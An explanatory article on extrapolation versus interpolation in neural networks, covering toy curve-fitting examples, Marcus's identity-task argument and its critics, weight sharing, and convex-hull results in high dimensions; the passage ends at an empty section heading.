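# Extrapolation as a comparison for generalising outside the training range, and how far it holds for neural networks

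## Interpolation, extrapolation and how a network is trained

Extrapolation means estimating a quantity beyond the range of the observations, while interpolation means estimating it between observations. If an engineer hangs weights of 1 to 5 kilograms on a spring and records how far it stretches, an estimate for 3.5 kilograms is an interpolation and an estimate for 20 kilograms is an extrapolation. The second estimate may be badly wrong, because a spring under too much load deforms and no longer follows the recorded pattern. Both ideas belong to numerical analysis and statistics. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite early formal definitions from the 1940s by Kolmogorov and Wiener, who defined extrapolation as predicting the future of a random process from its past and present values.

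Neural networks are the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence. Since 1998, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a paper on their limits, researchers have also used "extrapolation" for what a network must do with an input outside its training data. The claim that networks interpolate but do not extrapolate has become a standard argument about what they cannot do. The comparison starts from the case of a single measured quantity, where both terms have an exact meaning.

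### Two functions through the same four points

Suppose that someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds y = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The interval from the smallest to the largest of these x values, here 0 to 3, is the training range. The obvious function is f(x) = x. Another is

g(x) = x + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3).

At each of the four measured points, one factor in the long product is zero. This makes the whole product zero, so g equals f at those points and both functions fit the data exactly.

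| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | about 2.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 |

The four measurements give no reason to prefer f to g. Most people would choose f because it is simpler, or because they know something about where the numbers came from. If they choose wrongly, the size of the error depends on where they use the function. Between 0 and 3 the two never differ by more than 1. At 4 they differ by 24, at 5 by 120 and at 10 by 5,040.

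Interpolation needs assumptions too. Multiplying the long product by 1,000 gives a function that still passes through all four points, but at 1.5 it is wrong by more than 560 if the truth is f. Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that infinitely many functions continue any set of data in either direction, and that people narrow the choice by asking for smoothness or simplicity. A modest assumption narrows the answer more for interpolation than for extrapolation. If we assume only that y never falls as x rises, the answer at 1.5 must lie between 1 and 2, which rules out g, but at 4 it can be anything from 3 upwards. If we assume instead that the slope is never steeper than 2, up or down, the answer at 1.5 again lies between 1 and 2, but at 4 it lies between 1 and 5, and at 5 between −1 and 7.

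*Engression* (2023), a paper on statistical extrapolation, gives the general rule. If no candidate function has a slope steeper than L, two candidates that agree on the observed region can differ by as much as 2Lδ at a distance δ outside it. If the only requirement is that the candidates keep rising, there is no limit to how much they can differ there.

Some assumption about the form of the function therefore has to come from outside the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions into three groups. A statistician may assume a formula for the whole function, such as a straight line, and estimate its constants from the data. She may instead assume that some property, such as steady increase or a repeating cycle, still holds outside the range of the data. Or she may rely on a known mechanism, as when physicists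 measure the gravitational constant in a laboratory and use it to calculate the energy a rocket needs. Extending the results of a drug trial from adults to infants is harder, because nobody fully knows the mechanism that connects the two.

Pfister and Bühlmann's own proposal belongs to the second group. They assume that a function behaves no more extremely outside the observed region than inside it. In the simplest version, its slope stays within the limits already observed. If f is known everywhere from 0 to 3, its slope there is always 1, so the rule correctly gives f(4) = 4. The slope of g over the same interval runs from −5 to 7, so the rule places g(4) between −2 and 10, but the true value is 28. The assumption is false of g, and no measurement between 0 and 3, however fine, would have shown this. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) makes the more general point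 that two statistical models can agree on everything observable and still contain different functions outside the observed region.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, written max(0, z). Units are arranged in layers. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer. Without the activation function, the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the network could represent only straight lines and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

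A neural network takes only numbers as input. An image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, and a word as a list of numbers that stands for it. The rule that turns an item into numbers is called its encoding.

Training a network means adjusting its weights so that its answers come close to the right answers on a collection of examples, called the training set. The usual method, gradient descent, needs a measure of error, such as the average squared difference between the network's answers and the right ones. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process.

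Fitting a model with one weight, y = wx, to the four points above illustrates the procedure. Training starts at w = 0, where the model outputs 0 for every input and the average squared error is 3.5. The slope of the error with respect to w is −7, so raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.7 and the error drops to about 0.32. The slope is now −2.1, so the next step takes w to 0.91, and the error falls below 0.03. After a few more steps, w is close to 1.

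Large networks are trained in the same way, but with millions or billions of weights. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, name backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent as the usual methods. Backpropagation efficiently calculates all the slopes at once, and stochastic gradient descent takes each step using a small random portion of the training set.

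This one-weight model could not be wrong outside the range, because its formula allows only straight lines through zero. A network can also produce lines that bend. For example, two ReLU units can give the output max(0, x) + c·max(0, x−3), where c is a weight. At 0, 1, 2 and 3 the second unit gives zero, so the network fits all four points whatever c is. At x = 4 the output is 3 if c is −1, 4 if c is 0 and 5 if c is 1. The training error does not depend on c, so gradient descent leaves c at its starting value, and the output at 4 depends on that arbitrary choice by the programmer.

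A training procedure arrives at one fit rather than another because of its inductive bias, which *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes as the properties that make some solutions preferable even though all fit the training data equally well. In a small example, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points exactly, once with 40 ReLU units and once with 4,000, choosing the inner weights at random and adjusting only the outer ones. The overall size of the outer weights, suitably scaled, was about 695 in the smaller model and about 159 in the larger, and the larger model's curve was visibly smoother. Favouring small weights had therefore favoured smooth curves. Smoothness is a reasonable guess between the points, but beyond the last point it is right only if the true function also stays smooth and well behaved there.

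### Test sets, distributions and support

A low error on the training set proves little by itself, so researchers also measure the error on a test set of examples held back from training. Success on the test set is called generalisation. The standard theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which sets how likely each possible input is. Belkin concedes that this assumption has significant limitations and adopts it because it is the simplest setting.

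The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. For Pfister and Bühlmann, interpolation happens inside the support and extrapolation outside it. The support can differ from the training range. If training inputs come only from the intervals 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, then 1.5 is inside the training range but outside the support. If they come from a bell curve, the support is the whole number line, so 4 is inside it even when the largest value in the training set is 3. For data with several variables, Balestriero and colleagues, like Ord, use a third boundary, the convex hull. With a single variable, the convex hull is the same as the training range.

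### The "interpolation regime"

Machine-learning theorists also say that a model "interpolates" its training data when it fits every training example exactly, and they call zero training error the "interpolation regime". This sense of the word doesn't depend on where a new input lies. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with geometric interpolation, but a page later they use "interpolation regime" for a new point that lies inside the data.

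Both f and g have zero training error, so both are in the interpolation regime in the theorists' sense, even when someone uses them to extrapolate to x = 5. The line y = x + 0.1 misses all four points, but its value at x = 1.5 is still an interpolation. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, argue that a fitted function, exact or not, can be used to interpolate or to extrapolate, and they criticise the habit of inferring from an exact fit that a network only interpolates.

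Theorists began studying models that fit their training data exactly because older textbooks warned that such models absorb the noise in their examples and do badly on new ones. Belkin and colleagues tested simple models of growing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model first fitted the training data exactly and had no predictive ability. With still more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still uses their term "interpolation threshold" for the point where training error first reaches zero. The test digits came from the same source as the training digits, so the result concerns generalisation within one distribution and is not evidence about what happens outside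 its support.

An exact fit to the training data does not guarantee generalisation of any kind. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) gives the example of a function that returns the right value at every training point and zero everywhere else. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments in which image networks reached almost zero training error on randomly assigned labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

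Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have mostly not been in the interpolation regime. During pretraining, the long first phase in which such a model adjusts its weights to predict the next piece of text, the training error stays well above zero. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports training and test errors that stayed nearly identical while model size grew by a factor of 500 and computation by a factor of 250,000. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) explains that when training goes through the text only once, each passage is new to the model when it is used, so the training error is in effect a test error. Anyone who says that a language model trained this way "only interpolates" must therefore mean something other than zero training error. Developers are now running short of fresh text and going over the same data several times.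 *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question whether an exact fit could be harmless for language models under such conditions.

### Distribution shift inside the support

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training inputs and that of the inputs a model meets later. It need not involve extrapolation. Suppose that 90 per cent of training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 10 per cent evenly between 1 and 3, and that in use the proportions are reversed. Every input is still inside the support of the training distribution, but most inputs now come from the region with the fewest training examples. No input is more than nine times as likely as before, so the average error can be at most nine times what it would be under the training distribution.

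That reasoning fails outside the support. Inputs between 3 and 5 had probability zero in training, so no multiple of their training probability can match a positive probability at test time, and the training error sets no limit on the error there. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) therefore use "extrapolation" only for inputs outside the support and treat a shift inside it as a separate, easier problem. One of their examples is a robot that has to reach a goal. A network trained on goals in one box-shaped region of space is likely to be accurate for new goals in that region, but can be arbitrarily bad for goals in another.

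They also single out inputs that combine familiar parts in a new way. If a training set contains only red squares and blue circles, a red circle has a familiar colour and a familiar shape, but the combination is new. Netanyahu and colleagues count it as outside the support, but it falls inside what Marcus calls the training space, which includes any combination of feature values from the training set. When all the data lie along one line in a plane, a new point off that line is neither between the old points nor further along the line. Ord calls such cases hyperpolation.

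If a network is trained on numbers from 0 to 3, then 4 is outside its training range. It is less clear what the range is when the input is a sentence, an image or a puzzle. Sentences can be ordered by length, but there is no smallest or largest grammatical construction. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal may have every pixel within the usual limits of brightness. A puzzle can use familiar shapes but depend on a rule that no training puzzle required.

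## Marcus's comparison: generalising outside the training space

The argument that networks fail because they cannot extrapolate began in a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s and 1990s, many psychologists used small neural networks to model how people learn language and reason, an approach called connectionism. Some hoped to eliminate the older theory that the mind stores rules and applies them to symbols. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that the networks then in use could not replace that theory.

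His evidence was what he called universals, relationships that people apply to any item. Someone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can conclude "frum" without knowing either word. Someone who learns that "blicket" is a verb can form "blicketing". The older theory explains this easily because a rule contains a variable, which is a placeholder such as x, and an operation such as "copy x" that works the same way whatever x is. A computer's copy instruction likewise works on patterns of bits that the machine has never held before.

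The argument has three premises:

1. People extend universal relationships to arbitrary new items.
2. For the networks that psychologists were using, this would require generalising outside the training space.
3. Networks of this kind, trained by backpropagation, cannot generalise outside the training space.

It follows that these networks do not explain how people extend universals. But Marcus named several networks with built-in variables that could do what these could not, and he thought that networks without variables might explain motor control, memory and the learning of skills. He also accepted that for every function in his paper some network has weights that compute it, but he claimed that training does not find those weights.

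### Feature values

Marcus treated each input as a list of two-valued features, such as animate or not animate, or 1 or 0. An input is outside the training space if at least one of its feature values never occurred in the training set. A new combination of values that each occurred in the training set is still inside the space.

Suppose the training set contains just two strings, 101 and 011. The string 111 is new, but it is inside the training space because a 1 has occurred in each of its three positions. The string 110 is outside the training space because no training string ends in 0. However, 111 is outside the convex hull of the training set, which contains only weighted averages of 101 and 011.

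Marcus added that, "informally", one could think of generalisation inside the training space as interpolation and generalisation outside it as extrapolation. The comparison with extending a curve comes from this remark, which his proof does not use. The comparison fits only loosely, because a feature with two values has no scale for measuring distance from the training data. An engineer who has tested weights up to 5 kilograms can say how far beyond that range 20 kilograms lies, whereas a value of a two-valued feature either occurred in training or did not.

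Whether a feature value is new depends on the encoding, so Marcus looked at how the psychologists had encoded their inputs. Geoffrey Hinton's network for family relationships had one input unit for each person. James McClelland's network for predicting which way a balance beam tips had one unit for each number of weights on a peg and one for each distance from the middle. Jeff Elman's network for predicting the next word of a sentence had one unit for each word. A new person, a larger number of weights or a new word therefore needs a unit that was 0 throughout training, so it is outside the training space. After training on 100 of 104 family facts, Hinton's network got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another, but those four facts concerned the same two families as the training facts.

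### Even numbers, blickets and reversed strings

The simplest universal is identity, f(x) = x, in which the output copies the input. Marcus built a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten hidden units between them, and gave it strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 strings, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it did not copy odd numbers correctly. For example, given ten ones, it changed the last digit to 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus also informally tested adults on a five-digit version, and they consistently answered 11111 with 11111.

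Marcus called the network's answer a perfectly reasonable induction. The last output was 0 in every training example, so "copy the other digits and end with 0" fits the examples as well as "copy everything", just as f and g both fitted the four points. Marcus was concerned with the difference between the network, which learned the first rule, and people, who infer the second.

For a second test, Marcus used a simple recurrent network, the type Elman introduced. It takes in a sentence one word at a time and keeps a copy of its hidden layer from the previous step, so its output also depends on earlier words. He trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", and then gave it "a blicket is a". People tend to answer "blicket". The network's output unit for "blicket" did not become active. Depending on the initial random weights, sometimes the unit for "rose" or "tulip"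 did, and sometimes no word's unit became strongly active.

One objection is that people have met the digit 1, and most of the sounds in "blicket", long before the experiment. Marcus therefore trained the identity network on all ten positions first and checked that it copied the last digit correctly. He then trained it to reverse strings, again using only even numbers, and it failed to reverse odd numbers correctly. The earlier practice had not helped because the last input was always 0 in the new task, and so was the target for the first output, where the last digit should go. Marcus concluded that generalisation depends on the training space of the particular function. People do not seem to have this difficulty. Told that W X H becomes H X W and that H K X becomes X K H, they turn S O C into C O S, and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters.

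### Why the last digit stays untrained

These failures follow from the arithmetic of backpropagation, which changes the weight between two units by

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit.

The learning rate is the step size. The output units in most networks of the time had an S-shaped activation function, which keeps the output o between 0 and 1. The error signal for such a unit is (target − o) × o × (1 − o). Suppose the output is 0.8, the target is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The error signal is −0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128, so a weight from a sending unit with activation 1 falls by 0.0128. A weight from a sending unit with activation 0 does not change, however large the error is.

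When all the training numbers are even, the last input unit is 0 in every example, so its weights keep their random starting values throughout training. Marcus likens the unit to one added to the network after training.

Similarly, on the output side, each unit's error signal depends only on its own target and activation. Training makes the weights into the first nine outputs produce copies, but it makes the weights into the tenth produce 0, because that output's target is always 0. The copying does not transfer from the nine to the tenth. Marcus called this training independence. More examples of the same kind do not help, so a network trained on "an X is an X" with 999 words would still fail on the thousandth.

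The outputs are not completely independent, because training adjusts each weight leading into the hidden layer using the errors of all the outputs together. This lets a network treat items alike if they have occurred in similar contexts. For example, Marcus trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it the new beginning "John blickets". It activated Mary and Susan equally, at about 0.70, as a person might. But when he trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, the activation of Mary fell. He argued that a person who kept hearing that sentence would be at least as willing as before to accept "John blickets Mary".

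In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman reported a similar result and judged it more favourably. His artificial language had 1,030 possible sentences. He trained a network on a sample of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" occurred as a subject but never as an object, and looked at what it predicted after "the girl talks to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, "boy" was an unlikely continuation. After 10,000, the network predicted it, because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", which did occur as objects. With much more training on the same sentences, the prediction faded. Elman thought this was sensible, since a gap that persists through a lot of data is probably not accidental. For example, English speakers say "the ice disappeared" but not "she disappeared the ice".

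Elman's result does not contradict Marcus's proof. The unit for "boy" had been active in training, so by Marcus's definition the test stayed inside the training space. Elman pointed out that "outside the training space" could mean either a familiar word in a new position or a feature the network had never received. Marcus's claim was about the second, but Elman thought the first was the more important problem.

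### Seven lies between six and eight

Twenty years later, Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, retold the experiment in an essay on the many-layered networks that by then dominated artificial intelligence. He wrote the result in ordinary numbers, as f(15) = 14, which makes it harder to see why the network had to extrapolate. With ten binary digits, the even numbers run from 0 to 1,022, so every odd number except 1,023 lies between two training numbers, as 7 lies between 6 and 8. If the network received each number as a single quantity, copying 7 would be interpolation. But it receives ten separate digits, and the last digit of 7 is 1, a value that digit never had in training.

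How a digit is encoded as a number also matters. Take one linear unit with input x and output wx + b, where the weight w and the constant b both start at 0. The task is to copy a digit, but every training example is the digit 0. The usual code represents this digit as the number 0, so the input and target are both 0, the output is already right, and training leaves w and b unchanged. Given the digit 1, the unit still outputs 0.

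If the digit 0 is coded as −1 and the digit 1 as +1, the input is no longer zero, so the weight does change. In training, the unit outputs −w + b, and the target is −1. Each training step raises w and lowers b by the same amount, until they settle at w = 1/2 and b = −1/2. Given the digit 1, the unit then outputs 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, halfway between the two codes. It still has not learned to copy its input, which would require w = 1 and b = 0.

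In *Extrapolation in NLP*, a paper on language processing that answers Marcus's essay, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) found a code that works. They represented the digit 0 by the number 1 and the digit 1 by the number 0, and left out the constant. In the one-unit case, training now has to turn 1 into 1, so w becomes 1. Given 0, the unit returns 0, which is the code for the digit 1. Leaving out the constant is essential because, with a constant b that also starts at 0, w and b would each reach 1/2, and the answer would again be halfway between 0 and 1.

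| Code for digits 0 and 1 | Constant | Values after training on digit 0 only | Output for digit 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | yes | w = 0, b = 0 | 0 | digit 0 |
| −1 and +1 | yes | w = 1/2, b = −1/2 | 0 | undecided |
| 1 and 0 | yes | w = 1/2, b = 1/2 | 1/2 | undecided |
| 1 and 0 | no | w = 1 | 0 | digit 1 |

The same learning rule gives three different answers here, and only one is identity. Mitchell and colleagues call their trick a cheap hack that breaks down as soon as more than one digit is fixed in training. One of their three other solutions turned the whole string into a single number and fitted a straight line. On the odd numbers, a plain one-layer network had an average squared error of 0.99, while all four alternatives had errors below 0.0001. They concede that turning the string into one number avoids the difficulty Marcus had in mind. The method also depends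 on the straight line, and they note that with S-shaped units the fit would not stay close to identity very far beyond the training range.

Marcus had already replied in 1998 to the idea of representing an input as a single number. He argued that a unit that can hold any value and pass it on unchanged is equivalent to a computer's memory register with a copy instruction, so a network built from such units implements symbol manipulation rather than offering an alternative to it. He added that if a network succeeds only with a carefully chosen encoding, the encoding explains the success.

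The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. Mitchell and colleagues report his view that no method extrapolates, and that a method that appears to extrapolate has found a representation in which the new cases resemble the old ones and interpolates there. They answer with the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict that a comet would return after 75 years, when the longest orbit known to Newton was half that. Dietterich could reply that Newton's law is such a representation, since it treats comets and planets alike. But even if the last step is interpolation, the hard part is finding the representation before the answer is known.

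### What people bring to the task

The premise about people is uncertain because nobody knows a person's full training set. Elman compared Marcus's networks to animals deprived of some part of normal experience. Kittens raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop the nerve cells that respond to them, and Japanese speakers have trouble telling r from l. An infant in a laboratory has already had months of sights and sounds, whereas a network usually has only its training set. An item can therefore be new in the experiment even though the infant is familiar with all its features.

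In *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns*, Hadley (2001) saw no reason to accept that people who complete "a blicket is a" are generalising outside their own training space. Although "blicket" is a new word, its sounds and letters are familiar, and a plausible encoding would contain nothing an English speaker hasn't met. Marcus's proof relies on an encoding with one unit per word, so Hadley thought it was up to Marcus to show that people encode words that way.

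Marcus had two objections to encodings that spread an item over shared features. The first is that some new items will still contain a new feature, such as one more weight on the balance beam than any in training. The second is that the output can be ambiguous when a network has to name two people at once. Suppose that units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, units 3 and 4 Victoria, units 1 and 3 Penny, and units 2 and 4 Mike. To name both of Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, Hinton's network must activate all four units, but the same four units would also represent "Penny and Mike".

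Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, examined the related idea that earlier learning leads a network to represent similar things alike. A network that has learned the names of colours may come to represent red, green and blue alike, so that what it then learns from "John painted the chair red" carries over to green. But people also understand "John painted the chair mango", even if they have only learned about mango as a fruit. If John paints the chair "aka", they can report that the chair is aka without knowing that this is the Japanese for red. Phillips doubted that a learner would have met such words in the contexts needed to represent them like colours.

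The best-known evidence that people need no such preparation comes from an experiment that Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) describes it and returns to the networks' failure. Seven-month-old infants heard three-syllable sequences that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard sequences of new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Overall, the infants showed more interest in the pattern they had not heard before. Marcus's team also trained a network on the same material, but it did not generalise to the new syllables, again because the weights for those syllables had never changed. The team concluded that infants extract algebra-like rules, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

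The psychologists James McClelland and David Plaut did not accept Marcus's conclusion. They agreed that a network can only generalise where patterns of activity overlap, but in their view the overlap could be anywhere in the network. Suppose an infant's hearing registers whether a syllable repeats the one before it. Then "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" have no syllable in common but both give "different, same", while the ABA sequences give "different, different". A learner could tell these patterns apart just by counting how often things occur. This explains the experiment without rules, but it assumes a sameness detector that works on any syllable, which is close to what Marcus said the networks lacked. The experiment cannot show whether such a detector is innate or learned, or whether it counts as a rule.

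Hadley pointed out that people given "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog" can complete "Blicket biffle biffle" within seconds. They cannot have practised this pattern, because English doesn't have it, and he argued that connections in the brain change too slowly for them to have trained on it in that time. He concluded that they must be combining skills they already had. Hadley therefore thought the challenge was to show that a network without symbols could solve the blicket task as a side effect of earlier training, rather than that it could be trained on the task. This challenge fits today's language models better than Marcus's own test does, because their weights stay fixed while they process a prompt.

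Mitchell and Bowers add that people find the even-number task easy only because they notice that the input and output are strings of the same digits in the same order. If the experimenter used different symbols at each position and shuffled the output order, so that "!h*7@" had to become "8j?:y", people would find an unseen symbol much harder to handle. The usual network is always in a similar position, because nothing in its design connects the last input with the last output.

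### Sharing weights

Engineers can build that connection into the network. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the input. Engineers use convolution for images so that a detector for an edge or an ear works anywhere in the picture. With shared weights, an error at the fourth digit also changes the weights that process the fifth, so the weights for an input that was always 0 in training no longer stay at their random starting values.

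Mitchell and Bowers tested weight sharing on a five-digit binary version of the identity task, training on the 16 even numbers and testing on the 16 odd ones. They compared two single-layer networks that differed only in that the convolutional one shared weights. Over 100 runs, the ordinary network got an average of 12 per cent of the odd numbers right, and the convolutional one got 100 per cent. The technique dates from 1980, almost two decades before Marcus posed the problem.

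The infants' task required sharing weights across words instead of positions. For each of 12 syllables, the network received three digits showing where in the sequence the syllable occurred. In "wo fe wo" the digits for "wo" are 101, and in "wo fe fe" those for "fe" are 011. One filter can learn to respond to 101 and another to 011, and because every syllable shares the same filters, it does not matter which syllable produced the digits. After training on 32 sequences, the network with sharing classified all the test sequences correctly, while the same network without sharing scored 45 per cent, about chance. The test had only four sequences, but the result follows from the network's design.

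Marcus's proof therefore holds for networks that adjust every weight separately, but not for networks that share weights. It is less clear how much this weakens his larger argument. In 1998 Marcus had already considered a network with one input unit and one output unit that copies a string one digit at a time. He accepted that it would solve the identity task, and called it an implementation of the symbolic program "for each digit, copy it". A convolutional network applies the same operation at every position at once. By that standard, it succeeds because its designer built in an operation over a variable, which here is the digit at a given position.

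Mitchell and Bowers partly accept this. They describe algebraic rules and weight sharing as two ways to make a system work the same way whichever word fills a place, except that their network holds a copy of the rule for every word. But the designer does not supply the whole rule. Mitchell and colleagues, who also solved the identity task by convolution, point out that the same design can learn to multiply by a power of 2, which in binary means shifting every digit along. The network still has to learn what to do with a digit, and the design ensures only that it does the same thing at every position. This is a strong inductive bias, and in both tasks a person chose it after studying the problem, since the network for digits would not have worked for the syllables.

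Mitchell and colleagues found the same need in ordinary language, where no feature was new. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. They tested a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. When they swapped the sentences in contradictory pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.9 to 78.1 per cent. A version with the symmetry built in scored 85.7 per cent in the usual order and 85.2 per cent after the swap. This version was slightly worse overall on the standard test set, so choosing by that score alone would have meant choosing the network that had not fully learned the relationship. The original network's drop in accuracy was much smaller than in the even-number task, since it still got most of the swapped pairs right.

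### From training space to training distribution

By 2018 Marcus was making a broader claim. He divided generalisation into interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond the space they occupy, and argued that the networks of the day were good only at interpolation. He saw their need for enormous amounts of data, their tendency to be fooled by small alterations and their trouble with open-ended inference as extensions of the problem he had found in the 1990s. He granted that convolution solves one class of cases like his identity task, where an object keeps its identity when it moves. He also granted that adding altered copies of the examples widens the training space, though he thought this more useful for images than for language. He considered neither method general and saw no general solution within deep learning.

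The essay described the training space as "a cloud of points" around the examples, whereas the 1998 description was in terms of feature values. The two descriptions do not cover the same inputs. In binary, every odd number differs from some even number only in its last digit, so it is as close to the training set of even numbers as any new string can be. A cloud that extended equally in all directions from the even numbers would also include the odd numbers.

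In 2025 Marcus applied the argument to language models trained to reason step by step. His article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, discusses a study of such models by researchers at Apple. It includes what he calls the training distribution argument, which he dates to 1998: networks of various kinds generalise within the distribution of their training data, but their generalisations "tend to break down" outside it. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the even-number experiment as an early case of distribution shift and distinguished approximating a function, which he says language models do extremely well, from learning it. In his newsletter post *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he describes the condition for breakdown as being "far enough from the space of trained examples". His explanation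 has hardly changed, and in another post he blames the lack of explicit variables and of operations over them.

The 1998 proof does not apply to these claims. It concerns an input unit that is 0 throughout training and output units whose weights change separately. A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens, so it receives an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" as a series of familiar tokens. It also uses the same weights at every position in the text. By the 1998 definition, "a blicket is a" is therefore inside the training space, much as Hadley argued it is for people, and nothing follows from the proof about how the model will continue it. "Tend to break down" is a claim about what happens in practice, and testing it requires a way to tell which inputs are outside the distribution, as the last digit does in the even-number example.

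## Is a new input inside the data? Convex hulls and learned representations

One exact way to decide whether an input is outside the training data is to treat inputs as points and check whether the new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points. The numbers that encode an input serve as its coordinates, so a picture with 784 pixels becomes a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two variables, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

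Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points. A new input x lies in the hull of the training points x₁, …, x_N if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N.

By this definition, a prediction for a point in the hull is interpolation and a prediction for any other point is extrapolation.

Suppose a model estimates rents from the number of rooms and the floor area, and its training set contains a one-room flat of 30 square metres, a one-room flat of 50 and a five-room flat of 150. A three-room flat of 100 square metres is in the hull, halfway between the second flat and the third. A five-room flat of 40 square metres is outside the hull, although both values are within the training ranges. Only one training flat has five rooms, so the only weighted average with five rooms is that flat itself, which has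 an area of 150. SAS (2019), a maker of statistical software, warns that it is easy to extrapolate without noticing when there are several variables. A point can be within the range of every variable and still be an extrapolation, which cannot happen with one variable.

The more variables an input has, the more likely it is to fall outside the training range of at least one. If each variable's training range covers 90 per cent of new values, and the variables are independent, a new input with 100 variables falls within all the ranges only about once in 38,000 cases. The convex hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so a new input is even less likely to fall inside it.

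### How many examples the hull needs

Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls in the convex hull of a training set of realistic size. They support this with a theorem from 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, when d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This threshold is about 51 points for d = 20 and about 1.1 × 10¹³ for d = 100. However, the theorem only describes the limit as d grows, so it gives no probability for either of these dimensions.

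A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies to whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others, not to whether a new point lies in the hull of all N. If each of a million points has a 1 in 100,000 chance of lying in the hull of the rest, about ten of them will, yet a new point will almost certainly fall outside.

*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives thresholds that do apply to a new point. The threshold is about d^((d+1)/2) for a ball and about e^(d/2) for Gaussian points, whose coordinates each follow a standard bell curve. These results are also asymptotic.

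| Dimensions d | 2^(d/2)/d, ball, as first stated | d^((d+1)/2), ball, corrected | e^(d/2), Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 51 | about 4.6 × 10¹³ | about 22,000 |
| 100 | about 1.1 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁰¹ | about 5.2 × 10²¹ |

The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, since the hull needs far more points than they supposed. The number also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) recounts that the number of points needed for their hull to fill most of a cube grows exponentially with the dimension d, while for a ball it grows faster than exponentially.

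A rough calculation explains the Gaussian threshold. In d dimensions, a new Gaussian point typically lies about √d from the centre. Along the direction from the centre to that point, the positions of the N training points follow a standard normal distribution, and the furthest is at about √(2 ln N). If √d is greater, the new point lies beyond every training point in that direction, so it must be outside the hull. The two distances are equal when N = e^(d/2).

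The same calculation shows that a new point can lie well outside the hull. With 100 dimensions and 50,000 Gaussian training points, the new point is about 10 units from the centre, while no training point reaches further than about 4.7 in the new point's direction. This bears on an objection that Yousefzadeh and Mollick consider, that new inputs leave the hull only because there are so many dimensions, and by so little that the prediction is still interpolation for practical purposes. But the training points are also about 10 units from the centre, and each lies outside the hull of the rest. The new point is therefore no more unusual than the points used to fit the model, whereas a 20-kilogram weight is very unusual for a spring tested only up to 5 kilograms.

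### Images and their embeddings

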